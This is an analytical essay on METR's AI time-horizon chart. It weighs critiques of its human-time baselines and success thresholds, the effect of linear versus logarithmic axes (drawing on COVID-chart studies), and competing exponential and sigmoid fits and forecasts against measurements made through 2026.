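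The 30% figure dates from March 2025, when the best model in the study had a horizon of about an hour. It was already old when Witkin used it, and it does not describe the models of late 2026. METR's reply was in the original paper, where Kwa and colleagues reported that models succeeded less often on messier tasks but did not appear to be improving more slowly on them. Their evidence was limited, because none of the tasks scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, and the researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. OpenAI's staff requests and METR's new judgement tasks are closer to such work. The results on these support both Witkin's claim about the gap and METR's claim that models are improving at messy work too.

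### Human times as a measure of difficulty

Witkin considers the human completion times an even greater weakness. By his count, METR had about three successful attempts per task, by engineers it recruited mainly through its employees' professional contacts. It paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly, and only the fastest person on each task earned the bonus for speed. When METR watched recordings of 50 attempts, it found that on short tasks people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

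METR and other defenders of the chart answer that such errors don't change the slope of the line. That is true only if every task time is off by the same factor, which Witkin doubts. A specialist may save little time on a two-minute task but a lot on a ten-hour one. If so, the long tasks are shorter than METR thinks, and the true line is less steep.

In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested part of this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, including tasks that rest on a few attempts or on an estimate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. An error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would multiply or divide them all by 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler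 could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which could change the doubling time, and asked METR for the data. Witkin's argument about specialists also concerns an error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task.

To test whether human time tracks difficulty for AI, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI systems and compared this with how long the task takes people. Overall, the two correlate well. But between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart gives both the same vertical distance. The models now at the top of the chart are well past the 30-minute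 mark. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

### Software tasks and the 50% bar

In the spring of 2025, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued that the four-minute horizon METR's chart gave GPT-4 was arbitrary. They wrote that one could assemble a reasonable set of word-counting and question-answering tasks averaging 30 seconds on which GPT-4 would score 50%, and another set averaging 20 minutes with the same score. They also objected that METR had tested only software tasks, while people on social media were applying the result to thinking in general.

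METR took up the second objection that July in its post on how horizons vary across domains. It estimated horizons from existing benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, science questions, video and computer screen use, and found them rising in every area, mostly at rates similar to those in software. But horizons for operating a computer by sight were about 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. The results show that software was not the only area improving, but also that "AI" has no single horizon. Software may still be a favourable case. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and so train models on them. Epoch warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up.

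Marcus returned to the chart in May 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached about 16 hours and some commentators said it had broken METR's test. Marcus replied that this was true only at 50% success. He said the test still had plenty of room at 80% success and more at 95%, and he thinks these systems are weakest on reliability.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a member of METR's staff, illustrates how much the threshold for success matters. METR estimated that 19 software tasks in its set would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. The count of 14 is relevant to someone who can run an agent several times and keep the best result, while the count of four is relevant to someone who has to rely on a single attempt.

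Marcus's objection has held up better for the height of the curve than for its slope. METR's 80% horizons have grown at a similar rate to its 50% horizons, so on METR's tasks, requiring 80% success delays each milestone without changing the trend. The trend may be different for OpenAI's staff requests, if Naam is right that the internal 80% horizon has hardly kept pace.

### What the choice of metric can settle

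A company deciding whether to hand work to an agent needs to know how often the agent succeeds at that kind of work and how often a person has to step in. OpenAI's 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for serving code are more useful for this than any single horizon, as is its September finding that people had intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. METR's 50% chart can't show either rate, and Naam is right to object when people use it as though it could.

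METR's chart is better for measuring the rate of change because each new model faces largely the same tasks and scoring, but the result still depends on the unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like the degrees on a thermometer. A chart can show that horizons on METR's tasks doubled in 3.6 months, but not that AI became twice as capable, or whether a doubling at 20 hours is a bigger improvement than a doubling at 20 minutes.

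People who disagree about the charts can test their views against each other if they name the tasks, the success rate and the date. Marcus did this in May, when he guessed that Mythos would complete under 20% of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid online work. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* said it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of 2026. METR's estimate of 27 hours implies that in November the best public models still failed at nearly half of 24-hour tasks, on a harder set of tasks than the one in that forecast.

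## How the vertical axis changes what readers see

Readers who agree to measure AI systems in hours can still see different patterns, depending on whether the chart's vertical axis is linear or logarithmic. Suppose a time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every seven months. It reaches four hours after 14 months and 16 hours after 28. On a linear axis from 0 to 16 hours, the four-hour point, halfway through that period, is a quarter of the way up. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 16 hours, it is halfway up, because the increases from one to four hours and from four to 16 are both fourfold.

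| Months | Horizon | Height on the linear axis | Height on the logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 6% | 0% |
| 7 | 2 hours | 13% | 25% |
| 14 | 4 hours | 25% | 50% |
| 21 | 8 hours | 50% | 75% |
| 28 | 16 hours | 100% | 100% |

On the linear chart, half the climb happens in the last seven months, so growth seems to have only just taken off. It will seem that way whenever someone redraws the chart. Seven months later, the horizon is 32 hours, the axis covers twice the range, and the 16-hour point drops to half its former height. On the logarithmic chart, the line is straight and bends only if the growth rate changes, so the faster trend since 2024 is easier to see, as foxphilip points out in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

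The scale also affects how much an error seems to matter. According to foxphilip, policymakers should watch the slope, and it doesn't matter whether a model's true horizon is 12 or 16 hours. The gap between 12 and 16 hours takes up a quarter of the height of the linear axis above and a tenth of the height of the logarithmic one.

### What people understood from COVID charts

In the spring of 2020, newspapers and governments also had to choose between linear and logarithmic scales. The New York Times used logarithmic charts of deaths and explained that this scale shows exponential growth better. *Mapping the Landscape of COVID-19 Crisis Visualizations* (2021), a survey of published charts, found 14 that offered both scales and six that offered only a logarithmic one. The rest were linear.

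In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed 2,074 US residents a chart of total American COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020, randomly assigning each person to a linear or logarithmic scale. One question was whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. According to the researchers' blog summary, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group. For a similar question about an invented disease, the paper's regression results imply that about 92% of the linear group and 10% of the logarithmic group answered correctly.

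Guessing between two periods would be right about half the time, so many people in the logarithmic group were probably not guessing. They may have judged by the slope. A logarithmic curve gets flatter when the growth rate falls, even if weekly deaths are still rising, so a week with more deaths can look less severe.

Romano and colleagues also asked both groups to forecast total deaths one week later. The linear group's average forecast was 63,429 and the logarithmic group's was 71,250. The actual total was 54,256. The two groups were about equally confident.

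A reader of the blog post objected that the questions suited linear charts. They were mostly about how many deaths a single week had added, which a linear chart shows directly as a distance. The reader thought a logarithmic chart might better show whether changes in behaviour had slowed transmission, and noted that the experiment's logarithmic chart had no marks between 10,000 and 100,000. The researchers replied that they couldn't rule this out. *Is my visualization better than yours?*, a later experiment in Lithuania, used small tick marks between the labels, which the researchers considered especially important on a logarithmic axis.

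Some evidence supports the reader's view. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that people anticipated exponential growth better on a logarithmic chart, at least at growth rates of around 31%, because they only had to continue a straight line. The American result may differ because US deaths were no longer growing exponentially by mid-April 2020, and the total was close to a straight line on the linear chart. Perhaps people forecast best on whichever scale makes the recent trend look straight.

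Ryan and Evers (2021) found less difference in accuracy between linear and logarithmic charts than their title, *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, suggests. In two forecasting studies, with 266 and 403 people, their preregistered tests showed no effect of the scale. They found larger errors on the logarithmic charts only after changing the analysis, arguing that the original plan left in extreme answers and reduced statistical power. In another study, 384 people ranked countries by how soon their cases would double, and did about equally well on either scale. Most forecasts were too low on both scales. But only 43% of participants in a further study could identify the main feature of a logarithmic chart after the researchers had explained it.

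The strongest evidence of misreading is that people who see a logarithmic chart have trouble telling how much a quantity grew in absolute terms. Readers of METR's familiar logarithmic chart may make the same mistake and not notice that the latest doubling added more hours than all the earlier ones together.

### Whether the scale changed policy views

A reader can misjudge a chart and still want the same policy. Romano and colleagues concluded that the scale also changes policy preferences, but only some of their analyses support this. The table shows the difference between the linear and logarithmic groups before and after the researchers adjusted for other answers. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the scale had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

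| Effect of seeing the linear chart | Simple comparison | With all adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about the health crisis | slightly higher (p = 0.081) | higher (p = 0.038) |
| Support for closing businesses | no clear difference (p = 0.621) | lower (p = 0.012) |
| Preferred reopening date | 2 days later (p = 0.464) | 15 days later (p = 0.037) |
| Willingness to wear a supplied mask | no clear difference (p = 0.970) | lower (p = 0.029) |
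| Support for a tax to buy masks | no clear difference (p = 0.780) | higher (p = 0.046) |

Because the researchers assigned the charts at random, the simple comparison is safer than the adjusted one. Some of the adjustments controlled for things the chart itself had changed, such as whether people answered the comprehension questions correctly. Only about one in ten people in the logarithmic group got the question about an invented disease right, compared with nine in ten in the linear group. Comparing only those who got it right therefore sets a few unusually skilled readers of logarithmic charts against nearly everyone who saw a linear one. These groups may well differ in their politics or habits for reasons unrelated to the axis.

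The adjusted results are also odd, because people who saw the linear chart wanted businesses to stay shut longer but were less supportive of shutting them at all. The researchers suggested that a steadily rising line made the crisis look too long for people to tolerate a full closure, and they told a reader of their blog that they had not expected this result. If the simple comparison is right, this pattern does not exist.

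In *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,500 people in Canada between 3 and 5 April 2020. One group saw a linear chart of total cases in Canada, another a logarithmic version and a third no chart. Participants rated their support for the instruction to stay at home from 0 to 10 and said when they expected nearly everyone to be allowed back to work. The three groups gave essentially the same answers to both questions.

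Sevi and colleagues offer two explanations but can't tell which is right. Canadians may have had firm opinions by then, or they may have seen so many charts of both kinds that one more made no difference. Scores also had little room to rise, since 54% of respondents gave the maximum of 10.

Ryan and Evers did find an effect on policy views. In their largest study, 891 Americans each saw charts for four countries, always including the United States, and rated them on seven-point scales. Those who saw logarithmic charts expected slower growth, perceived less danger and were less inclined to agree that the country should ban gatherings and close businesses. The effects on perceived danger and policy views were a little over half as large as the effect on expected growth. In a smaller study of 265 people, the average rating for expected growth was 5.3 with linear charts and 4.48 with logarithmic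 ones. Support for strict measures differed much less, averaging 5.42 with linear charts and 5.16 with logarithmic ones.

These results are less certain than they look, because the analysis treated each person's four ratings as if they came from four people. If everyone had given the same rating four times, the true margin of error would be twice the reported one. Even then, the policy effect in the 891-person study would be statistically significant, but the one in the smaller study would not.

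Question wording may explain much of the disagreement between the experiments. In the larger study, Ryan and Evers asked people whether, based on the graph, they would wear masks more or less than they did now, and the group shown the logarithmic scale gave lower answers. In the smaller one, they asked whether people planned to wear a mask in public, and the scale made no difference. They attributed this to the second question being less sensitive. But that question also resembles the Canadian team's, which asked what people supported rather than what the chart suggested to them. The scale seems to affect what people infer from a chart more than what they already think. Also, three of the four countries in the American study were foreign to the participants, who probably had weaker opinions about closing businesses in Poland than in their own town.

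The choice between linear and logarithmic scales had modest effects on policy views. Even in the adjusted analysis by Romano and colleagues, the scale changed people's worry by only about a third of the gap between Democrats and Republicans. A short video explaining logarithmic scales, which Ryan and Evers showed some people before the charts, reduced the effect of the scale but didn't remove it.

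### A score with a ceiling and a horizon without one

A reader misled by a chart of COVID deaths can check the numbers themselves. People disputed which deaths to count, but once they agreed on that, 40,000 deaths were twice as many as 20,000, so changing the axis scale changed only how the curve looked. With AI capability, people also disagree about what numbers to put on the axis.

Benchmark scores level off near 100%, but a time horizon has no upper limit and its curve can keep getting steeper. The same test results can produce both curves. For example, a benchmark might have ten tasks that take a person 1, 2, 4, 8 minutes and so on up to 512. Each new AI system might solve one more task than the last, in order from shortest to longest.

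| Tasks solved | Score | Longest task solved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 16 minutes |
| 6 | 60% | 32 minutes |
| 7 | 70% | 64 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 128 minutes |

The score rises by ten points each time, while the length of the longest task doubles. Readers therefore see steady progress towards a limit on a chart of the score, but accelerating growth on a chart of the task length in minutes with a linear axis.

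METR's real tasks behave somewhat like this. In December 2025 the forum user shash42 argued in *How to game the METR plot* that horizons might add little to plain accuracy. shash42 reproduced the familiar straight line on a logarithmic axis using only each model's overall success rate and the lengths of the tasks, and assuming the same slope for every model. A commenter noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on METR's tasks, GPT-5 about 70% and o3 about 66%, yet the horizon of Opus 4.5 was roughly twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. A sceptic could chart the scores instead, the commenter said, and present the year's progress as another ten percentage points.

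A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the exponential trend does not depend on the logistic curve METR fits, since quite different curves also produce it. The employee thought the trend arose because the tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of their length and models' raw scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. Shash42 accepted that the choice of curve probably didn't matter.

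That reply is an answer to the charge that the trend is a statistical artefact, because METR's method doesn't force scores to rise steadily. If models had stopped improving, the horizons would have stopped growing. But it also means that calling the growth "exponential" depends on measuring it in hours. Another commenter on *How to game the METR plot* found it "a bit circular" to treat the logarithm of task length as the natural scale for competence and then discover steady progress on that scale. The commenter still thought the exponential growth of horizons was hard to dispute, given six years of data and similar trends in other datasets.

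### Why capability has no natural unit

The commenter who compared the three models added that intellectual performance rarely has a unit everyone can agree on, as running and weightlifting do. Someone who lifts 100 kilograms lifts twice as much as someone who lifts 50. But an IQ of zero would not mean zero intelligence, and a player with twice another's chess rating is not twice as good at chess.

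A system with a higher benchmark score is probably better at what the benchmark tests, but the score does not show how much better. For some purposes, any score above zero might be a breakthrough, as when a system solves a few problems that nobody could solve before. For others, such as running unattended, any score below 99.9% might be almost worthless. Even if capability never falls as scores rise, a steady rise in scores is compatible with capability that is speeding up, slowing down or growing at a constant rate.

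A vertical axis in hours seems easier to interpret than one in accuracy, because a doubling of hours is a doubling of a real quantity. *How to game the METR plot* credits METR for using hours and argues that task length says more than accuracy about automation, since much work is organized by the hour. The commenter doubted that hours of human work are also units of skill. If one engineer solved 75% of METR's tasks and another solved 65%, converting their scores to hours would rate the first about three times as good, which few employers would believe.

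Both points can be right. An organisation deciding how large a job to give an AI system has reason to count in hours, with the same caveats about reliability and messy tasks that apply to any time horizon. But the same line can't show whether AI systems are becoming more intelligent at an ever faster pace, because the answer depends on the unit. Thomas Kwa, one of the lead researchers on METR's 2025 paper, wrote in a 2026 post for METR that people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that he doesn't think the evidence fully supports.

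### The flat stretch in METR's scale

Even if a reader accepts hours as the unit, equal distances on METR's chart may not mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, unlike elsewhere on the chart, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI systems.

They reached this result by separating how hard a task is for AI systems from how long it takes a person, using a method from educational testing. An exam board can work out which questions are hard by looking at which students answer them correctly, without asking anyone how hard the questions seem. In the same way, the statisticians used the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to estimate an ability for each system and a difficulty for each task. If p is the chance that a system solves a task, then

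log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

where α is the system's ability, θ is the task's difficulty and β is a constant that is the same for all of them. METR's method in effect assumes that θ rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let the relation bend, and it came out close to straight except in the flat stretch.

To check that the bend was real, they fitted their model to part of the data and used it to predict results on tasks left out of the fit. On average, it predicted better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For some of these, the new horizon fell outside METR's original confidence interval. For the strongest systems, the two methods gave nearly the same success curves.

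The flat stretch changes what a straight line on the chart means. Suppose, to exaggerate, that all tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were equally hard. A steadily improving system would start to succeed at all of them at about the same time, and its horizon would jump from 2 minutes to 30. That is nearly four doublings, which would take more than two years at METR's original rate of one every seven months. The actual stretch is only nearly flat, so the jump is less abrupt, but steady improvement in ability should still appear on a logarithmic chart of horizons as a line with a steep section.

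METR's line has no such flat stretch. METR assumes a constant relation between time and difficulty and places each system according to its results on all the tasks, which smooths the stretch out. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates to fit METR's axis, the estimates almost matched METR's points, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. Their corrected horizons fitted METR's less well. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability on these tasks than of hours. The same points show steady growth in units of ability and exponential growth in hours.

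This weakens the common inference that each doubling on the chart has been an equally large achievement. The jump from a 4-minute horizon to a 15-minute one, for instance, made little difference to a system's chance of success at any task length. None of this settles which unit is right, because the ability scale measures the odds of solving METR's tasks, and a step on it may not be worth the same amount in real work at every level.

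For tasks within the range of today's leading systems, the relation between human working time and difficulty has been close to straight. But the tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed run only to about 30 hours, and they see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same pattern. If difficulty hardly rises between a day and a week of human work, horizons could rise sharply after a small improvement in the systems. The line could instead flatten if difficulty rises steeply, even while the systems keep improving as fast as before.

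## Which curve is drawn through the points

Some people who extend METR's line into the future compare the present with the first weeks of the pandemic. In his September 2025 post *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, recalled that in early 2020 politicians and journalists kept treating a pandemic as a remote possibility, although anyone who extended the case counts could see it coming. He thought people who dismissed AI as a bubble were making the same mistake. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer repeated the comparison in February 2026 in *Something Big Is Happening*, an essay that spread widely on X. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* found the analogy common in the industry, because repeated doubling looks tiny for a long time and then becomes enormous.

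The technology broadcaster John Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, objected that COVID infections followed a logistic curve, a kind of S-curve, rather than an exponential one, and had to level off because the virus would run out of people to infect. He thought AI still had plenty of room to grow, since it uses less than 1% of the world's energy, but he expected its effects on daily life to arrive as a series of S-curves, with bottlenecks that give people time to adjust.

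His objection doesn't undermine the warning Schrittwieser intended. People who extended the case counts in February 2020 were right about March, even though the curve bent later. The first waves also bent long before the virus ran out of people to infect, because governments closed businesses and many people stayed at home. So knowing that a curve must eventually flatten doesn't help much in predicting when it will.

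### Schrittwieser's dated predictions

Schrittwieser predicted that AI models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and that at least one would match human experts across many industries before the end of that year. When he wrote, GPT-5 had the longest horizon on METR's chart, at 2 hours 17 minutes. At METR's seven-month doubling time, the horizon would reach just under seven hours by the end of June 2026, so his eight-hour prediction was slightly above the old trend.

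If METR's 50% horizon is the test, the first prediction came true early. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos reached about 16 hours in May. The Opus 4.6 estimate is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Ajeya Cotra of METR in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Someone who leaves an agent alone for a day also wants more than an even chance of success. If Mythos had the usual ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons, its 80% horizon was only about three hours.

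The second prediction is harder to judge. Schrittwieser based it on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark in which professionals compare an AI system's work with a human expert's in 44 occupations. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the expert in about 71% of comparisons, so on that benchmark the prediction came true a year early. But GDPval tasks come with instructions and files at the start, which real jobs often don't, and models still fell short of an employee's standard when Epoch AI tested them on its own work.

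### Two pandemic curves that missed

During the pandemic, some curves drawn through official data ran too high and others too low. On 5 May 2020 the White House Council of Economic Advisers published a chart of daily COVID deaths in the United States with a dotted line, labelled "cubic fit", that fell to almost zero by the middle of May. The Washington Post had already reported that a White House model with the same result had encouraged officials who wanted to reopen the economy. The council said the curve was meant to summarise the data, but it continued past the last day of data, and readers naturally took that part as a forecast.

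A cubic is a polynomial with terms up to the third power of time. It can follow a rise and the beginning of a fall quite closely, but it doesn't account for infection, contact between people or the effect of reopening. Beyond the data, the highest power dominates and the curve goes steeply up or down. In effect, the council had assumed that deaths would fall about as fast as they had risen, but they fell much more slowly. In mid-May the country was still recording well over 1,000 deaths a day, and the summer wave began before the number came close to zero.

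The British government missed in the other direction. On 31 October 2020, when Boris Johnson announced a second lockdown for England, his scientific advisers showed a slide of scenarios for deaths that winter. The highest curve, from Public Health England and the University of Cambridge, peaked at more than 4,000 deaths a day in December. It assumed no new restrictions and no change in people's behaviour. The advisers presented it as a scenario, not a prediction, but newspapers put the 4,000 figure in their headlines.

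The lockdown began on 5 November, so nobody can know what would have happened in December without it. Deaths peaked at under 500 a day in November, then reached about 1,250 a day in January 2021, after the more contagious Alpha variant had spread. But the scenario's figures for the weeks before the lockdown could be checked. Carl Heneghan, a professor of evidence-based medicine at Oxford, pointed out that the scenario implied about 1,000 deaths a day by the start of November, when the actual figure was between 200 and 300. The modellers had made the curve about three weeks earlier and had since produced lower ones. The official statistics regulator then criticised the government for using figures without publishing the data and assumptions behind them.

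Both errors came from the choice of curve, not from the death counts. The American economists forecast deaths by extending a polynomial, while the British scenario used an early growth rate even though growth had already slowed. Each curve also suited a policy that its presenters were already considering.

### Why a straight line and a sigmoid both fit METR's data

Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates each model's horizon without using its release date. The growth over time is therefore a pattern in the results, and the dispute is about which curve fits it now and will continue to fit it.

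The early part of a sigmoid is almost identical to an exponential. A sigmoid is 1% below the matching exponential when it reaches 1% of its ceiling, 10% below at 10% of the ceiling, and 50% below at the inflection point, which is halfway up. If horizons eventually level off at 100 hours, a model with a 10-hour horizon would be only about an hour short of the exponential. METR's confidence intervals are far too wide to show such a gap.

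METR's 2025 paper mentioned a sigmoid as an alternative, but said that the best-fitting one had its inflection point far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, got a very different result. These University of Pennsylvania researchers took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted this curve:

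h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date, σ is the S-shaped function METR uses for success rates, and γ is the ceiling. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

Each side could show that its curve fitted well. METR's straight line through the logarithms of the horizons has an R² of 0.98. Ge and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 27 for their sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. METR's data are in minutes, so the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes.

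The results differ because the two teams measured error differently. If a curve is 25% too high everywhere, it misses a 4-minute horizon by one minute and a 160-minute horizon by 40. Squaring those errors in minutes gives 1 and 1,600, so the total depends almost entirely on the last few models. Giving GPT-2 a horizon of five minutes instead of two seconds would count no more than missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes by five. When error is measured in logarithms, the two 25% errors count equally.

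Using logarithms also has a drawback, because a straight line can fit a whole series very well while the last few points are starting to bend away from it. METR's points span about 12 doublings, and over such a wide range an R² of 0.98 is compatible with typical errors of around 40%, or about an hour for a model with a 160-minute horizon.

Ge and colleagues warn that the errors of 27 and 340 are not directly comparable. They chose their sigmoid to minimise squared error in minutes, whereas METR chose its line to minimise error in logarithms, so comparing the errors in minutes favours the sigmoid. Ge and colleagues also tested both curves on the same 15 points they had used for fitting. An exponential is in effect a sigmoid whose ceiling is extremely far away, so if the same measure of error is used for both, the best sigmoid will always fit at least as well as the best exponential, even if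 growth really is exponential.

The fitted sigmoid also conflicted with a measurement available when the paper appeared. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, in this case June 2025. The leading models then had horizons of about two hours or a little less, so the curve levels off at four hours at most. But by mid-January 2026, according to Cotra, METR had put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours. The paper is dated three weeks later, and that model is not among its 15. Including it would probably have moved the inflection point later.

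### A model with a reason for the bend

Ge and colleagues accept that the data alone can't rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau, so they also propose a second model to explain why a plateau might occur. In this model, an AI system's capability is the product of two parts. One is the base model, which improves with more data and computing power. The other is reasoning, the step-by-step problem solving that OpenAI began to train into its models with o1 in September 2024. Each part follows its own sigmoid, so rapid progress in reasoning can hide a slowdown in base models.

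The fit put the inflection point at 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The researchers expect a plateau to follow unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

They also prove that a simpler version of the model, which multiplies together several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points, grows exponentially at first, then at a falling rate as one technology after another levels off, and then flattens. On a logarithmic chart, this curve can only get less steep, so it does not describe METR's trend, which got steeper in 2024. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted can speed up, because reasoning enters partway through.

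The evidence for sigmoids within this two-part model is weaker than it looks. The version with two sigmoids had an error of 204, compared with 2,875 for the version with two exponentials, but METR's simpler single exponential had an error of 340. The two-part versions were fitted to results on individual tasks and then scored on horizons in minutes, so a poor score may reflect that mismatch more than the shape of the curve.

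### The forecasts against later measurements

METR's exponential and the two-part model give similar forecasts until about 3 July 2026. After that the exponential keeps climbing and the two-part model flattens.

Checking them is complicated because METR has changed its tasks twice. METR (2026) cautions that growth rates over the whole period can't be compared directly between the original tasks and the enlarged set of January 2026, because it did not re-estimate horizons for all the older models. As a crude correction, the table shows horizons from the enlarged set divided by 1.55, the factor by which the change raised GPT-5's horizon. The last column starts from o3's horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025 and doubles every 207 days.

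| Measurement | Horizon | Adjusted to the original tasks | METR's seven-month trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | about 8 hours | about 5 hours |
| May 2026, Claude Mythos | 16 hours | about 10 hours | about 7 hours |
| November 2026, best public models | 27 hours | no simple adjustment | about 13 hours |

The single sigmoid, which levels off at four hours at most, soon proved far too low. The Opus 4.6 result alone could not rule it out, because the lower end of that model's interval is about three and a half hours after the same adjustment. But later estimates are much higher than the one for Opus 4.6.

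The two-part model did better until the summer, but only because it followed METR's line, and both were too low. Its reasoning part was halfway to its ceiling in June 2026, when METR's line was at a little over seven hours. The model's plateau should therefore be roughly 15 hours, well below the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November. Their estimate comes from a new set of tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

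METR's original exponential also failed as a forecast, because horizons grew faster than it predicted. Doubling every seven months multiplies horizons by about 3.3 a year, but *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, puts the newer pace at about ten times a year. Its author expected growth to return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate, a doubling every 3.6 months, still amounts to almost exactly tenfold growth a year.

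Someone looking for a slowdown could still point to two of METR's published figures, but they can't show whether growth slowed during 2026. The figures rose from 12 hours in February to 27 in November, nine and a half months later, which gives a doubling time of about eight months. They come from different sets of tasks, and the new tasks may be harder for AI systems than old ones of the same length. The February figure may also have been too high. Determining whether growth slowed would require results for old and new models on the same tasks.

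Cotra's forecasts show how much one new point can change an extrapolation. In January 2026 her median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. After the result for Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. METR's November figure is much closer to her first guess, though it comes from harder tasks than she had in mind.

The Pennsylvania team's claims became firmer in the meantime. The February paper has a question as its title and describes continued exponential improvement as "a plausible viewpoint", although its abstract says the data do not support exponential growth. The version accepted at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, is called *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still puts the inflection point in the past and still says the aim is to show how fragile exponential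 forecasts are, not to provide a rigorous alternative. It adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

METR's seven-month line was indeed fragile, and its forecast missed. But the replacement curve missed by more, and the direction of its error would have left readers less prepared.

### Four shapes that fit equally well

A fairer way to compare curves is to fit them all to the same data with the same measure of error. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post from early 2026, does this with METR's results on individual tasks. It uses much the same kind of model as Nguyen and Fithian did later, and tries four shapes for the growth of ability over time, which all fit about equally well. The table gives the average predicted dates at which the 50% horizon reaches a month and 125 years of human work. Some forecasters associate the 125-year threshold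 with fully automated coding.

| Shape of growth | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law, slightly faster than exponential | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic, accelerating | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating, with a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

Excluding the saturating curve, the forecasts for a month of work are less than a year apart. Those for 125 years of work differ by more than two and a half years. Each forecast has an interval, such as June 2031 to October 2033 for the steady exponential, but the interval assumes the chosen shape is right, so it leaves out the largest source of uncertainty. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, and found that the data barely changed the date assumed at the start.

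In this analysis, the steady exponential fitted about as well as the saturating curve. That supports the modest claim by Ge and colleagues that a plateau was compatible with the data available in early 2026, but not their stronger claim that the data are evidence against exponential growth.

A METR researcher replied in the comments that the data go back to 2019 and that some of the shapes would probably fit the earlier years badly. He expected a steady exponential and a slightly faster power law to fit the whole period best. The author refitted all four curves to the full data, and they still scored about the same, though the early models produced a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed well. A longer history helps to choose between the curves only if the same process was at work throughout, and the change of pace in 2024 gives reason to doubt that.

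In the most recent check on METR's trend, on 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human completion times. Doubling times moved by less than 10%, which is less than two weeks for a doubling time of four months, and the confidence intervals around the horizons became 14% wider. These results make it less likely that careless timing of the human testers produced the trend. But a single doubling time can describe the whole trend only if growth is exponential, so little change in the estimate can't show that an exponential is the right curve to extend.

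### Reasons to expect a bend

Since several curves fit the points, forecasters need a theory of what drives the growth. Epidemiologists had one in 2020. They could estimate how fast the virus spread and how many people were still susceptible, though they could not predict how people would behave. The mechanisms proposed for AI imply different curves.

Ge and colleagues expect a slowdown because they think each technique eventually stops producing gains. Cotra describes a reason horizons might grow faster. A one-hour programming task is hard to divide because each step depends on the last, but a project that takes months can usually be split among several people. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage a larger project and assign pieces of it to others. Horizons could then jump from weeks to years without a matching improvement in the underlying models. Cotra thinks this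 probably won't work completely, because dividing a project well requires someone to understand all of it.

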